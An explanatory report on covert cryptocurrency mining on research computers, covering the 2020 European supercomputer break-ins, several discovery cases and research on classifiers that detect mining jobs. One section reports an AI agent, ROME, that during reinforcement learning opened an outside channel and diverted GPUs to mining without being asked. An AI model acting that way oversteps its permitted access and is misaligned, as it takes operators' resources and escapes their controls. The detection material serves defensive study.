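ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, was one of the first to close. On Monday 11 May, its staff disabled logins because of a "security exploitation" on the login nodes but let running and queued jobs continue, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack Hits ARCHER Supercomputer in UK* (2020). DefenseMirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked* (2020) reports that, the same day, the high-performance computing centre in Stuttgart posted a notice saying it had shut down its flagship machine, Hawk. Most of the other German and Swiss dates below come from ITPro's *Supercomputers across Europe taken down by crypto-mining malware*.

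| Date in May 2020 | Centre | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 11 | ARCHER, Edinburgh | Staff disabled logins |
| Monday 11 | Stuttgart | Staff shut down Hawk |
| Same week | bwHPC, which coordinates research computing in south-west Germany | Reported an incident affecting five clusters in Stuttgart, Ulm, Karlsruhe and Tübingen |
| Wednesday 13 | University of Bath | Staff took the cluster offline |
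| Thursday 14 | Leibniz (near Munich), Jülich and Dresden | Staff closed access to their supercomputers |
| Weekend of 16–17 | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Staff closed access from outside |

Some centres probably acted a little earlier than these dates suggest. On the evening of 13 May, a user named Steffen (2020) asked on an Aachen mailing list whether Aachen's cluster was affected. He linked to status pages from Edinburgh, Stuttgart, Mainz and Leibniz, and had read on a blog that Jülich was also unreachable. RWTH Aachen replied the next day in its public *Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems* (2020) that, as far as it knew, its systems were safe. WeLiveSecurity (2020), a news site run by the security company ESET, reported an estimate that the attacks might have hit up to nine German supercomputers.

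Intruders had been inside some systems for about four months before the May shutdowns. In *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), an interview published by the Leibniz centre (LRZ), its director Dieter Kranzlmüller mentions "the beginning of the year when the first hacks were observed". DefenseMirror also dated the attacks from January. Nobody closed anything until May, however, so investigators may have worked out the date afterwards from old logs, rather than staff observing the hacks in January.

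### How one stolen login opened several centres

The intruders moved between centres by logging in as real users. For example, a researcher might have accounts at two centres and often connect from the first to the second to copy data. An intruder who controls the first centre's machine may be able to capture the researcher's password or SSH key for the second. The intruder's login at the second centre then looks like a normal one. If the intruder also gains administrator privileges there, every other user of that machine is exposed, and some of them will have accounts at a third centre.

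Davenport, who led the response at Bath, explains that British researchers typically start on a university cluster and move up to regional and national machines. Some may also have reused a password or key across sites, which Duo, a login security company, thought would have made it easy to move between them.

Infosecurity Magazine quoted the response team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, as saying the attacker was "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". The attacker connected through compromised servers in Poland, Canada and China, at least some of which belonged to universities. A login from a foreign university might look less suspicious to an operator than one from an unknown commercial server, because scientists routinely log in from universities abroad.

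Operators have limited ability to prevent this. In written answers to the state legislator Benjamin Adjei, the Bavarian government pointed out that scientists have to reach these machines from outside and that the centres do not control the computers they connect from (*IT-Sicherheit in systemkritischen Einrichtungen* (Adjei, 2020)). Davenport thinks SSH was suited to defending against an attacker who was outside, perhaps listening to the network. It protects much less when the attacker already controls the computer at one end of the connection.

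When ARCHER reopened on 21 May, its users needed both a key and a password, so stealing just one was no longer enough to get in. Five days later, staff and researchers at a British research computing meeting discussed further measures, such as replacing ordinary keys with certificates or a shared login service, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020).

### Forty hours at Bath

The most detailed public account of the response comes from the University of Bath, which had no specific plan for a security incident on its cluster, Balena. Because of the pandemic, no IT staff were on campus, and online examinations were due to start the following Monday.

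At 23:23 on Monday 11 May, the manager of the Balena cluster, who was on paternity leave, forwarded its system administrator an email about "issues" with ARCHER. He had received the email only because he belonged to a technical group for Britain's regional supercomputers. Davenport thinks the subject line understated the email's contents.

Nothing more happened until 13:36 the next day, when the administrator, the university's IT security manager and a research software engineer started working on it together and asked Davenport to take charge. They began with the accounts, and by 16:16 the security manager had found one that gave onward access to Balena and had notified the incident response team for British higher education. At 18:04 the administrator reported no sign that anyone had gained administrator privileges, but wanted to stop connections from Balena to other machines. Davenport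 approved this three minutes later. By 23:01 they were ready to tell the response team that intruders had used this route to reach both Balena and the university's general Linux service.

Within about ten hours of starting to look, the team at Bath found how the intruders had got in. They knew what to look for, as the other American centres did in the Bitcoin case after the first centre's alert. The team later treated 3 May as the start of the attack, so the intruders had around nine days before anyone at Bath started looking.

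On Wednesday afternoon the administrator concluded that Balena itself was compromised. The security manager agreed, and at 15:27, 40 hours after the first email, they told users that Balena was offline. Davenport doesn't record what changed the administrator's mind.

The best-known evidence reached Bath only after this, at 23:58 that night, when the engineer passed on an email from the regional group. It described two hidden files that an intruder had used at another site. One gave the intruder administrator privileges, and the other was probably a tool for altering logs. The group included a digital fingerprint for each file but warned that the fingerprints might vary between sites. Davenport told the team to forget about the fingerprints, because nobody has a legitimate reason to keep a file with that name and those privileges. This was sensible advice, since a search for an exact match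 can miss a file that the intruder has changed even slightly.

Balena stayed offline for nine days. The company that had installed it had gone into liquidation, and the cluster's administrator ran into technical problems when he tried to rebuild it with a newer version of its operating system. The team didn't know which software flaw the intruders had used, so they couldn't be sure the newer version would fix it. On 20 May they decided to bring the cluster back with an updated copy of the old version, and it reopened on the afternoon of 22 May.

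Bath required password changes only from people who had used Balena between 3 and 15 May. Davenport decided against resetting the passwords of all 25,000 users of the university's systems just before the examinations. This was a gamble, because the intruders could have installed a program to collect passwords. The team had found no evidence of such a program, but the engineer noted that it is hard to prove there wasn't one.

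To reopen ARCHER, Edinburgh restored the machine's local files to their state before the break-in, scanned the rest, and reset every user's password and key. As a result, requests that users handled through its self-service system rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, according to *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020), which Edinburgh's computing centre wrote for its funders. Leibniz planned to let users in only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. at first, so that staff could watch more closely. Its main machine, SuperMUC-NG, returned to unrestricted use on 16 June, and its smaller Linux cluster on 1 July.

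### How the warnings travelled

Simpson and colleagues write that ARCHER's supplier, Cray/HPE, raised the alarm after recognising traces of an attack that another site had warned it about. According to Davenport, Jülich told Cray in Germany, which told Cray in Britain, which told ARCHER. Jülich must therefore have known about the problem by 11 May, three days before the reported date of its own shutdown. How Jülich found out is not public.

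The chain worked, but Davenport counts it as a failure of international communication, and I think the criticism is fair.

The message got through only because two centres happened to share a supplier and people at each step decided to pass it on, so a centre with a different supplier might not have heard.

Davenport is just as critical of what happened inside Britain. The groups that ran the half-dozen regional machines kept information to themselves. About 40 universities had their own clusters, and those with no link to a regional machine were much worse off than Bath. Bath had problems too. On Wednesday morning Davenport discovered that the university's mail system was classifying the team's incident emails as spam. Senior managers were also poorly informed. The pro-vice-chancellor for research asked for an update on 19 May because of a rumour, and the head of the university was "pretty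 angry".

EGI's response team reached more people on Friday 15 May by publishing a notice with technical signs of the intrusion that any operator could look for. The Swiss government's cybersecurity reporting centre, MELANI, wrote that the notice helped many computing centres around the world, including several in Switzerland, to find intruders and remove them. But it appeared four days after ARCHER closed and two days after Bath had received its list privately. Publishing such a list also lets the intruders see what investigators know, which may explain some of the earlier secrecy.

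### The evidence for mining

The same notice is the main evidence for mining. It covered two incidents at academic data centres that, according to the text quoted by SecurityWeek, "may or may not be correlated". The intruders used some of the machines to mine Monero and others to relay the miners' traffic. In one incident, they set the mining to run only at night, The Cyber Post reported. An intruder who only wanted to look like a miner would have had little reason to hide the mining, so the mining was probably genuine.

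It is much less certain that they were the same break-ins that closed the supercomputers. In its summary of the notice, the security company CloudSEK places the targets in China, Europe and North America, so they cannot all have been the European machines in the news. On 20 May EGI (2020) stated that attackers had targeted multiple supercomputers and other facilities across Europe, with mining malware "in some instances". It added that there was no evidence so far that the EGI federation's own data centres had been affected. MELANI, however, wrote that the attack had affected several EGI members.

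The two stories merged on 16 May, when the technology news site ZDNet published *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*. The headline gave the motive as fact, although the article acknowledged that none of the centres it listed had published details of the intrusions. Engadget's *Supercomputers across Europe have fallen to cryptomining hacks* then named ARCHER among the machines infected with Monero miners. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, was still presenting mining as the established purpose on 29 May, in *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020).

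The journalists had some technical grounds for connecting the two. According to Engadget, the security company Cado Security had found similar file names and the same software flaw across the attacks, which suggests the same intruders, or at least shared tools. But the same intruders might mine at one site, relay traffic through another and do nothing yet at a third, so mining at one site is only weak evidence of mining at another.

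ITPro, citing the blogger Felix von Leitner, reported that a supercomputer in Barcelona had closed because of mining malware. This is second-hand, and a statement from the centre itself would be much stronger evidence.

### The evidence against it

Edinburgh issued the clearest denial. A university spokesman said media reports "suggesting that this issue was cryptocurrency mining related are incorrect", according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). He also said there was no evidence of any effect on research, client or personal data. The university did not explain how it had ruled out mining, and its computing centre was still analysing the causes of the incident in July. But its staff, unlike the journalists, had access to ARCHER, so it should not count as a mining case unless better evidence appears.

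Kranzlmüller was more cautious about Leibniz. He called mining and the theft of Covid-19 research "mere theories" that he could neither confirm nor rule out. He said staff monitored the systems constantly and would immediately notice a sudden rise in power consumption.

This argument counts against large-scale mining, but not against a small operation. SuperMUC-NG had about 300,000 cores, and ten nodes with 48 cores each would be 0.16% of them. The extra power would be tiny compared with the normal changes as scientific jobs start and stop. On a busy machine, mining might add hardly any power, because it would mostly compete with other programs for processors that were already working.

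Some signs also suggest that the intruders never mined on the main part of these machines. CDRinfo (2020), a small technology news site, reported that the affected laboratories said the attack had reached only their login portals. A 48-core login node has 1/2,500 as many cores as the whole of ARCHER, and mining on one would be conspicuous because so many people share it. Edinburgh at first let existing jobs continue after closing logins, and Leibniz was still running jobs on 1 June. Staff who suspected a hidden miner among those jobs would have had a good reason to stop them. They may have let the jobs run because they had checked them and found nothing, or because they didn't want to ruin weeks of scientific work.

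At Bath, Davenport told the university's leadership on 19 May that there was evidence of "preparatory work by the hackers", but none either way about whether they had taken anything. His account does not mention a mining program on Balena. He and others were unconvinced by the press reports and thought the mining "might well be camouflage".

The mining could have been camouflage for another purpose. Once investigators find a mining program, they have an ordinary criminal motive for the break-in and may stop looking for another. Months of quiet access and a tool for altering logs would also suit someone who wanted more than a little Monero, but criminal miners need lasting access and clean logs too. And mining is a risky disguise, because it uses enough computing to attract attention. Davenport's suspicion is a reason to leave the question open, but he gives no evidence that points to a particular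 hidden purpose.

Espionage was the main alternative explanation at the time, since the FBI had just warned that foreign hackers were targeting Covid-19 research. Kranzlmüller doubted it because Leibniz had no major projects on the virus when the first break-ins took place, the data would be hard for outsiders to use, and scientists would publish the results anyway. These are good reasons to doubt that Covid-19 research was the target at Leibniz, but they don't rule out that the attackers wanted other research or the users' passwords.

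### What investigators have found since

Bavaria's state police took over the Leibniz investigation and worked with federal agencies and the police of other affected states. In August 2020 the Bavarian government told Adjei that the culprits, their motives and their goals were still unknown. MELANI also described the attackers' goal as unknown in its report on the first half of 2020. No prosecutor appears to have announced a result since then.

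In February 2021 ESET described Kobalos, malware it had found on supercomputers and other servers. On most of these systems someone had also tampered with the SSH software to steal users' credentials, and ESET thought this was one way Kobalos spread. Kobalos looked like a possible explanation for the events of May 2020, particularly because researchers had first identified it in late 2019, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Kobalos* (2021), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods.

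But ESET's researchers called the 2020 incidents "perhaps unrelated" to Kobalos, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Linux malware backdoors supercomputers*. Kobalos also doesn't mine cryptocurrency or do any other heavy computing, and ESET could not work out what its operators wanted, as Data Center Dynamics reported. Kobalos does show that somebody was breaking into supercomputers in this period for a reason other than mining on them. A stolen SSH login on a cluster is therefore poor evidence of mining unless someone also finds mining software.

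In June 2026, Davenport wrote that the attack seemed to have used a flaw that had no fix at the time, and that the "UNCLAS community", meaning people without access to classified information, "still doesn't know what the hack was". He probably meant the technical method rather than the motive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the response in 2020, so people with access to classified information may know more, but if so, they have not told the universities.

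## Who and what exposed hidden mining most often?

In the mining cases where the first signal is public, the operator's own staff or network monitoring usually picked it up. The signal was either contact with an outside system or an unusually heavy load on a computer. By contrast, staff at Edinburgh and Bath learned of the May 2020 break-ins from other institutions.

Four more cases help answer the question because how they were discovered is clearer than for Harvard or Sarov. In the most unusual of the four, no person intended to mine cryptocurrency.

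### An AI agent that mined during its own training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the training of a language model called ROME. The model works as an agent, running commands and editing files to complete a task instead of only writing an answer. Part of its training was reinforcement learning, in which ROME attempted a task inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running its code), a scoring step graded the attempt, and the training program adjusted the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely.

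Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some traffic resembled mining. The team first assumed someone had misconfigured the limits on outgoing traffic or an outsider had broken in. Both guesses were sensible, since intruders had mined on academic machines before.

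But the violations kept recurring, at irregular times and across several training runs. Staff then compared the times of the firewall alerts with system telemetry and ROME's training records. The strange traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code, and the agent's logs contained the commands that had caused it. ROME had opened a channel to an outside machine and diverted graphics processors from training to mining. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or required for the tasks.

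Matching times in this way can be strong evidence when there are several alerts. Suppose, with invented figures, that episodes of the suspect kind are running 10% of the time. A single unrelated alert would then fall within one by chance 10% of the time, but six independent alerts would all do so only once in a million. Timing alone can't distinguish an agent from an intruder who is active during the same episodes. The logged commands do, and few operators keep as complete a record of what their human users type.

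The team's first signal came from the firewall, not from its measurements of training progress. Mining took processors away from the training run and raised its cost, but neither effect seems to have alerted the team.

It is less clear why ROME mined. The team calls the mining an "instrumental" side effect of reinforcement learning, meaning that the agent did it as a step towards something else. This is an interpretation, and it is hard to see how mining would help with a coding task. The agent may instead have copied something it had come across, since many of its training tasks came from public code repositories. The team did not publish how long the mining lasted, what it cost, which cryptocurrency was involved or who would have received the coins.

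### A university that counted its alerts

In *Crypto-Hotwire* (2021), Coutinho, Pires and colleagues studied mining at their own institution, the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They examined security notifications from the first two months of 2018 and classified 144 as mining, all dated between 17 January and 28 February.

The university could learn of a suspect machine in three ways:

- A partner institution or government agency warned that the machine was communicating with infected mining machines elsewhere.
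- Monitoring of the university's network traffic showed contact with a mining pool.
- The machine itself produced an alert about abnormal behaviour.

Staff then went to the machine in person to check what it was for and what it was connected to, look for security holes, and search its files and browsing history for signs of mining. Dozens of active connections, for example, would look suspicious on a computer in the history department but might not on the same computer in a networking laboratory.

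The 144 notifications came from only about three machines, or roughly 48 each. The monitoring script inspected traffic throughout the day and restarted its count at midnight, so the same few computers typically produced six or seven notifications every day. Notifications fell on 24 January, when staff reinstalled some machines, but rose again the next day because staff had not closed the route by which the mining had started. Coutinho and colleagues describe illegal mining at the university as prevalent, but about three desktop computers are weak evidence for that.

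In one episode, frequent visits to the websites of two Bitcoin mining pools exposed the user. The user had also left a file of passwords on the computer, which let investigators see in the pools' records when each session started and stopped. Coutinho and colleagues think the mining would have been much harder to detect if the machine had communicated less.

Their laboratory test compared the network traffic of three computers that mined with that of three that ran ordinary desktop programs. The miners generated about as much traffic as the ordinary computers, or less, so an alarm based on the amount of traffic would have missed them. The university's monitoring worked because it checked where the traffic was going.

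### Two computers that were working too hard

CERN's *Incident Report* (2024) describes a break-in at a data centre that the European particle physics laboratory helped investigate. An administrator had noticed an unusually high load on one computing node and asked for help. Investigators first found no direct trace of an infection, but then spotted an outgoing connection that didn't belong to any visible program, which suggested that something was hidden. They eventually found concealed software connected to an outside mining pool, along with tools for stealing passwords.

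The intruders had hidden the program but not the work it was doing. The administrator noticed the mismatch without knowing the cause.

The public logbook of a physics laboratory at the University of California, Riverside, records a much smaller case. In *Malware incident* (2024), Pooyan, a member of the lab, describes finding one computer's processors unusually busy. The program responsible had the name of an ordinary system process that manages memory, so Pooyan first looked up a fix for memory problems and changed some settings. The program was a miner, which an intruder had probably installed after guessing a password. It ran for about two days, and the entry also dates the first sighting to two days earlier, so Pooyan seems to have noticed the mining almost as soon as it began and treated it as a fault for most of the time it ran.

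### The cases side by side

The table leaves out Edinburgh and Bath because nobody has shown that the intruders mined there.

| Case | Who noticed first | First signal | How long it ran | People involved | How the explanation was tested | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF-funded centres, reported 2014 | Staff at one centre | Unusual account activity, including an open foreign connection | Not public | One known | Staff found that the "research" was mining | What the foreign site was |
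| Harvard, 2014 | Not public | Not public | Not public | One known | Not public | How the university found out |
| Sarov, 2017 | The centre's security department, according to the centre | Not public; one weakly sourced report mentions an attempted internet connection | Up to five months | Three | Not public; the case ended in convictions | Whether a supercomputer ever mined |
| Rio de Janeiro, 2018 | Network monitoring, at least in the Bitcoin episode | Contact with mining pools | Up to six weeks, with breaks | Not public; about three machines | Staff inspected the machines | Who the miners were |
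| CSIRO, 2018 | CSIRO; the person or system is not public | Probably a loss of performance | Just over a month | One | Police searched the contractor's home and he confessed | What exactly raised the alarm |
| Academic data centres, reported May 2020 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Whether the same intruders broke into the supercomputers that closed |
| Data centre helped by CERN, 2024 | A site administrator | High load on one node | Not public | A group of unknown size | Investigators uncovered hidden programs and a link to a pool | When the mining began |
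| Riverside laboratory, 2024 | A member of the lab | High processor use | About two days | Not public | Memory settings came under suspicion before the miner did | Who broke in |
| ROME, reported 2025 | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Forbidden network activity | Not public | None; an AI agent mined | Staff matched alert times with the agent's logs | Why it mined, and for how long |

Network activity was the first sign of mining in three of the nine cases: the NSF-funded centre, Rio de Janeiro and ROME. Heavy load was the first sign in two, at Riverside and at the data centre that CERN helped. It was probably also the first sign at CSIRO, since the mining slowed its supercomputers. In the other three cases, the first sign is not reliably known.

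This pattern makes sense because a pool miner has to use processors and communicate with the pool, and different people are likely to notice each. A network team may see the outside connection without knowing what the computer is supposed to be doing. An administrator who looks after a few machines, or a scientist waiting for a job to finish, is better placed to notice the processor load.

High load is a weaker clue on a busy supercomputer than on a laboratory computer, because operators want their nodes to be fully occupied. A node at 100% becomes suspicious when the scheduler has assigned it no jobs, or only jobs that should be light. The Riverside computer stood out because somebody knew how busy it should have been.

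None of the nine cases is known to have begun with an electricity reading. Such readings could still be useful, because operators may not have been checking them.

Warnings from peers prompted the later searches in the American case and at Bath, but each warning depended on someone else's discovery. Rio de Janeiro regularly used outside warnings in its monitoring, although Coutinho and colleagues don't say how many mining notifications came from them.

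### Noticing a signal and understanding it

In three cases, people noticed something odd but first suspected the wrong cause. The American centre considered a stolen account, Pooyan suspected a memory problem, and the ROME team suspected a firewall setting or an intruder. These mistakes are understandable, because stolen accounts and bad settings are common and most strange readings have nothing to do with mining.

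The staff found the real cause by checking their first explanation against a different kind of evidence. The American centre examined the user's program, and the ROME team compared a firewall's records with an agent's logs. At the data centre that CERN helped, investigators found that the list of running programs didn't match the list of network connections.

A recurring signal also gives staff more chances to interpret it correctly. If the ROME alerts had stopped after the first morning, the team might have tightened the firewall and never looked at the agent's logs.

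### Did anyone inform on the miners?

No case is known to have begun with a confederate informing on the others.

The closest case is the break-in that CERN helped to investigate. About six months before that investigation, people who presented themselves as security researchers told the data centre that they had found serious holes in its defences. They had used the holes to gain access to the whole site, and they sent its administrators a report with recommendations. Some members of the group later turned to mining. The site tried to reinstall all its computing nodes, but the intruders kept their access. Members of the group had warned the site about its weaknesses but not about the mining, which an administrator discovered separately after noticing the heavy load.

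This is weak evidence that accomplices keep quiet, because most of the known miners may have worked alone. Of the miners in the table, only the Sarov engineers and the group at that data centre are known to have worked with others. A tip could also have led to the discovery at Sarov or Harvard, since neither institution has fully explained how it found out. Institutions that want people to keep reporting mining have little reason to reveal who reported it before.

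### Why the known cases give no detection rate

It is tempting to look at the table and conclude that hidden mining tends to get caught. But every miner in it was caught, because nobody can list the ones who weren't. The share of miners who are discovered is

detection rate = discovered miners / all miners

and the table has nothing to offer on the bottom half of that fraction. The figures below are invented to show how much this matters.

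| Invented example | All miners | Discovered | Never discovered | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detection | 11 | 10 | 1 | About 90% |
| Poor detection | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

Someone who sees only the ten known cases can't tell which row is true. Finding an eleventh case wouldn't settle it either.

Unpublished discoveries make the problem worse, since operators can find a miner and deal with it privately. If they made only one discovery in five public, ten public cases would mean 50 discoveries. There would then be about 56 miners if operators detected 90% of them, and 500 if they detected 10%. The cases in the table became public in different ways. An inspector general had to report to Congress, courts sentenced the Australian contractor and the Russian engineers, and a student newspaper reported on an internal Harvard email. The Riverside case is public because the lab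 keeps an open logbook. A miner on one laboratory computer for two days would not normally make the news, so there may be many more like it.

The same bias affects the signals. Suppose 20 of 100 miners are noisy and 80 are quiet, and operators catch eight of the noisy ones and two of the quiet ones. Noisy miners then make up 80% of the known cases but only 20% of all miners. In the same way, the real table could easily exaggerate how often mining causes an obvious disturbance. The table also reflects what operators chose to watch. A university that monitors traffic to mining pools will mostly find miners who contact pools openly.

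How long the known miners lasted is just as hard to interpret. Suppose an operator has a 5% chance each week of noticing a particular miner. The chance of noticing within n weeks is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is about 19% after four weeks and 64% after twenty. People who mine for a short time and stop are therefore likely to be missing from the record, and so are the few who manage to carry on for years. The known durations, from two days to a possible five months, can't be averaged into a typical time to detection.

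A fall in discoveries is ambiguous for the same reason. The university in Rio de Janeiro introduced countermeasures in February 2018, and Coutinho and colleagues write that mining attacks have been harder to identify since then. The countermeasures may have stopped most of the mining, or the remaining miners may have hidden their activity better.

An operator with two separate detection methods can make a rough estimate of what it has missed. Suppose network monitoring finds eight miners and load alarms find six, with four miners appearing on both lists. That makes ten different miners. The load alarms found four of the eight that network monitoring had already found, or half. If they are equally good at finding all miners, their six are about half of the total:

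estimated total = 8 × 6 / 4 = 12

So two miners probably escaped both methods. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. It works only if being caught by one method doesn't change a miner's chance of being caught by the other. A miner careful enough to keep both traffic and load low would tend to escape both, and the estimate would then be too low.

An operator can measure detection more directly by running its own mining jobs without telling the people who monitor the cluster, because it then knows how many there were to find. The result applies only to the kinds of mining tested, so a test with jobs that are easy to spot would make the monitoring look better than it is.

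## Can software recognise a mining job on a supercomputer?

In cases where the first sign of mining is known, a person or a network monitor usually detected it by chance. An operator might do better with a classifier, software that examines every job and identifies the kind of program it is running. Researchers have built several, and the best make very few mistakes in tests. But without a second kind of evidence, even a very accurate classifier would produce mostly false alarms, because miners are so rare among the thousands of jobs on a large cluster.

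### What a program's name is worth

The names in a supercomputer's accounting log often don't show what a job is running. Many compilers (tools that turn source code into a runnable program) call their output "a.out" unless the user chooses another name, so thousands of unrelated programs share that name. Copos and Peisert (2020) point out in *Catch Me If You Can* that a job log often records nothing more informative. Users also pick job names such as "my_job" and reuse them for different work.

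Python makes this worse, because the log may show only the name of the Python interpreter, whatever the user's script does. Operators can also see which software modules (ready-made packages that users switch on) a job has loaded, but these are unreliable too, because some load by default and users copy old job scripts that load modules they no longer need.

A vague name is therefore no reason for suspicion. A classifier has to use something other than a name the user types in, such as the program's behaviour or the contents of its file.

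### Why mining has a recognisable pattern

A mining program repeats one calculation, a hash function, for as long as it runs. Each hash function has its own mixture of arithmetic and memory access, and after millions of repetitions that mixture accounts for most of the processor's activity. A typical simulation is more varied because it alternates between computing, exchanging results between nodes and using the disk.

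Some scientific jobs can look like mining. Programmers call a job "embarrassingly parallel" if it splits into many calculations that don't depend on one another. For example, a physicist might run the same simulation thousands of times with different random starting conditions, or a mathematician might search a huge number of cases for a counterexample. Such jobs can keep every processor busy for days with hardly any traffic between nodes, and so can a program that tests hardware by running it at full load.

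Steady, heavy, isolated work is therefore a useful clue to mining, but much ordinary research also fits that pattern. A classifier needs finer detail about the work itself to tell the two apart.

### Counting events inside the processor

Modern processors can count internal events, such as instructions completed or failed attempts to find data in the processor's small, fast cache memory. Programmers normally use these counters to learn why their software is slow. Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, used them to recognise mining. "HPC" here stands for hardware performance counters, not high-performance computing, and they tested on two laptops.

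The researchers mined 11 cryptocurrencies and ran 11 other demanding tasks, including video encoding, Skype calls, a molecular simulation and a hardware stress test. They recorded each program 50 times on each laptop. Each recording lasted 30 seconds and sampled 28 kinds of event ten times a second, producing 8,400 readings. They reduced these to 336 numbers, 12 statistics for each kind of event, such as the mean and the variance.

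The researchers then trained a random forest on 90% of the recordings and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with different splits. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which picks a label through a series of yes-or-no tests on the numbers, and uses the most common label. It made no mistakes in separating mining from other work on one laptop, and about one in a thousand on the other. Accuracy was nearly as high with recordings of only five seconds.

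The classifier also worked on unfamiliar mining software. Gangwal and colleagues trained it on one Bitcoin program and tested it on another, using three programs in turn, and accuracy stayed at 99.7% or higher. This makes sense because every Bitcoin miner has to compute the same hash function.

The classifier worked on a second machine with the same model of processor, but not on a different model. This is less of a problem on a cluster than on a collection of laptops, because clusters typically contain many identical nodes. The operator would have to train the classifier once for each type of node.

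Monero has also replaced the hash function they tested with RandomX, which runs different random programs for each attempt. At 300 hashes a second, a single core makes 1,500 attempts in five seconds, so the differences between programs should mostly average out. The operator would still need new recordings to train the software on. Gangwal and colleagues think this is manageable, because a mining algorithm has to become public before a currency can attract miners.

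A miner could try to obscure the pattern by running other work at the same time, but that work would use computing power that could otherwise earn money. The study assumes that the miner won't do this because they want to earn as much as possible.

The larger weakness is the choice of innocent programs. The test recordings came from the same 11 tasks as the training recordings, so the near-perfect scores don't show how often the classifier would mistake an unfamiliar scientific program for a miner. The sample is also small. On the laptop where the classifier made no mistakes, it was tested on about 550 innocent recordings, some of them repeats. Even if all 550 had been separate, a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.5% could have produced the same perfect score.

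### Reading the power supply

Copos and Peisert used a single sensor to measure the electric current flowing into a rack of 36 nodes, 120 times a second. They did their experiments between 2015 and 2017 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, partly because of the Bitcoin mining at NSF-funded centres. The sensor was outside the computers, so it needed no software on the nodes and didn't slow them down. Someone who gained administrator privileges on a node could change what the node was doing but couldn't edit the readings.

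The programs were 12 standard benchmarks designed to imitate scientific software, and each ran 50 times. Two were too short to use. Copos and Peisert divided the recordings of the other ten into two-second windows, grouped the windows in fours, and trained a random forest on features such as the size and rhythm of the changes in current.

They reported two measures for each program. Precision is how often the classifier was right when it named that program. Recall is how often it detected the program when the program was running. The table gives some of the results with only one program running on the rack.

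| Benchmark | Kind of work | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMG | Solving large systems of equations | 100% | 100% |
| MINIFE | Finite-element calculation, as in engineering | 100% | 100% |
| BT | Solving equations from fluid dynamics | 94% | 97% |
| MG | Solving equations on several grids | 100% | 55% |
| EP | Independent, embarrassingly parallel calculations | 51% | 76% |
| CG | Solving equations by repeated approximation | 50% | 3% |
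| IS | Sorting whole numbers | 17% | 100% |

Copos and Peisert didn't test a mining program, but EP is the closest to one in structure, so its result matters most here. EP's current was nearly constant, with no pattern for the classifier to learn, and the classifier often confused it with CG. A miner would probably be hard to recognise for the same reason.

Mining's steadiness makes it easy to recognise from event counters but may make it hard to recognise from power use. Unlike the counters, a flat power reading doesn't show what kind of work a processor is doing, only that the amount is constant. It could still be a reason to look at a job more closely.

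Recognising a program is harder still when the rack is running several others. Copos and Peisert simulated this by adding power recordings together, which is reasonable because the power used by separate nodes adds up. Average accuracy fell as they mixed in more programs. MINIFE was still recognisable among ten others, with precision and recall of about 93%, because it draws a lot of power and has a distinctive pattern. A miner on one of the 36 nodes would have neither a high power draw nor a distinctive pattern. Metering every node would avoid the mixing but require far more equipment. An earlier study that they cite distinguished ten programs that way.

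### Comparing program files

The same program can behave differently when its input changes or when other jobs slow it down. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (Jakobsche and Ciorba, 2024) avoids this problem by examining the program file instead of the running job.

An ordinary hash, like the file fingerprints sent to Bath in 2020, misses a file that has changed even slightly. Jakobsche and Ciorba instead used a "fuzzy" hash, which security companies use to find new variants of known malicious software. A fuzzy hash cuts a file into pieces at points that depend on the content, computes a short code for each piece and joins the codes into one string. Two versions of a program usually have many pieces in common, so their strings are similar.

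To compare two strings, the software counts how many characters it would have to insert, delete, replace or swap to turn one into the other. It converts the count into a score from 0 (no similarity) to 100 (effectively identical). For example, the lists of function names in two versions of OpenMalaria, which simulates the spread of malaria, scored 79.

The data consisted of 5,333 program files from 92 labelled groups of scientific software on the university's cluster. For each file, Jakobsche and Ciorba computed a fuzzy hash of the whole file, one of the readable text inside it, and one of the names of its functions. A random forest then labelled 89% of the test files correctly. The function names contributed most to the classification, probably because programmers tend to keep them from one version to the next.

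The method reveals little about a Python script, because the program file it analyses is the Python interpreter. It also doesn't work when developers have removed the function names from a file, as they often do to save space. The data contained no mining software or other malicious programs, so the 89% measures only how well the classifier sorts legitimate scientific programs.

*SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that attaches a small piece of code to each program as it starts, computes the fuzzy hashes and sends them to a central database. For Python, it also fingerprints the script and lists the packages the script uses. The team ran the tool from December 2024 to March 2025 on LUMI, a working supercomputer in Finland with about 260,000 processor cores.

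Twelve volunteers ran 13,448 jobs, although one person accounted for 88% of them. The researchers labelled all but one of the programs in users' own directories from file and folder names. The remaining program had an uninformative name, so they compared it with the others. It perfectly matched a known copy of ICON, a weather and climate model, on all six of their measures. The copy also used software libraries for climate research, which supported the label.

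This shows clearly how an operator could identify a program despite its meaningless name. It is weak evidence about catching miners, because they would be unlikely to volunteer. The match was possible only because someone had given another copy of ICON a recognisable name. The tool also misses some programs, including those inside containers (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run).

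### Recognising a miner and noticing a stranger

A match from a classifier trained on mining software is fairly strong grounds for asking the user about the job, because the classifier is built to recognise that software specifically. But such a classifier can identify only programs it was trained on, as Copos and Peisert acknowledge of their own method.

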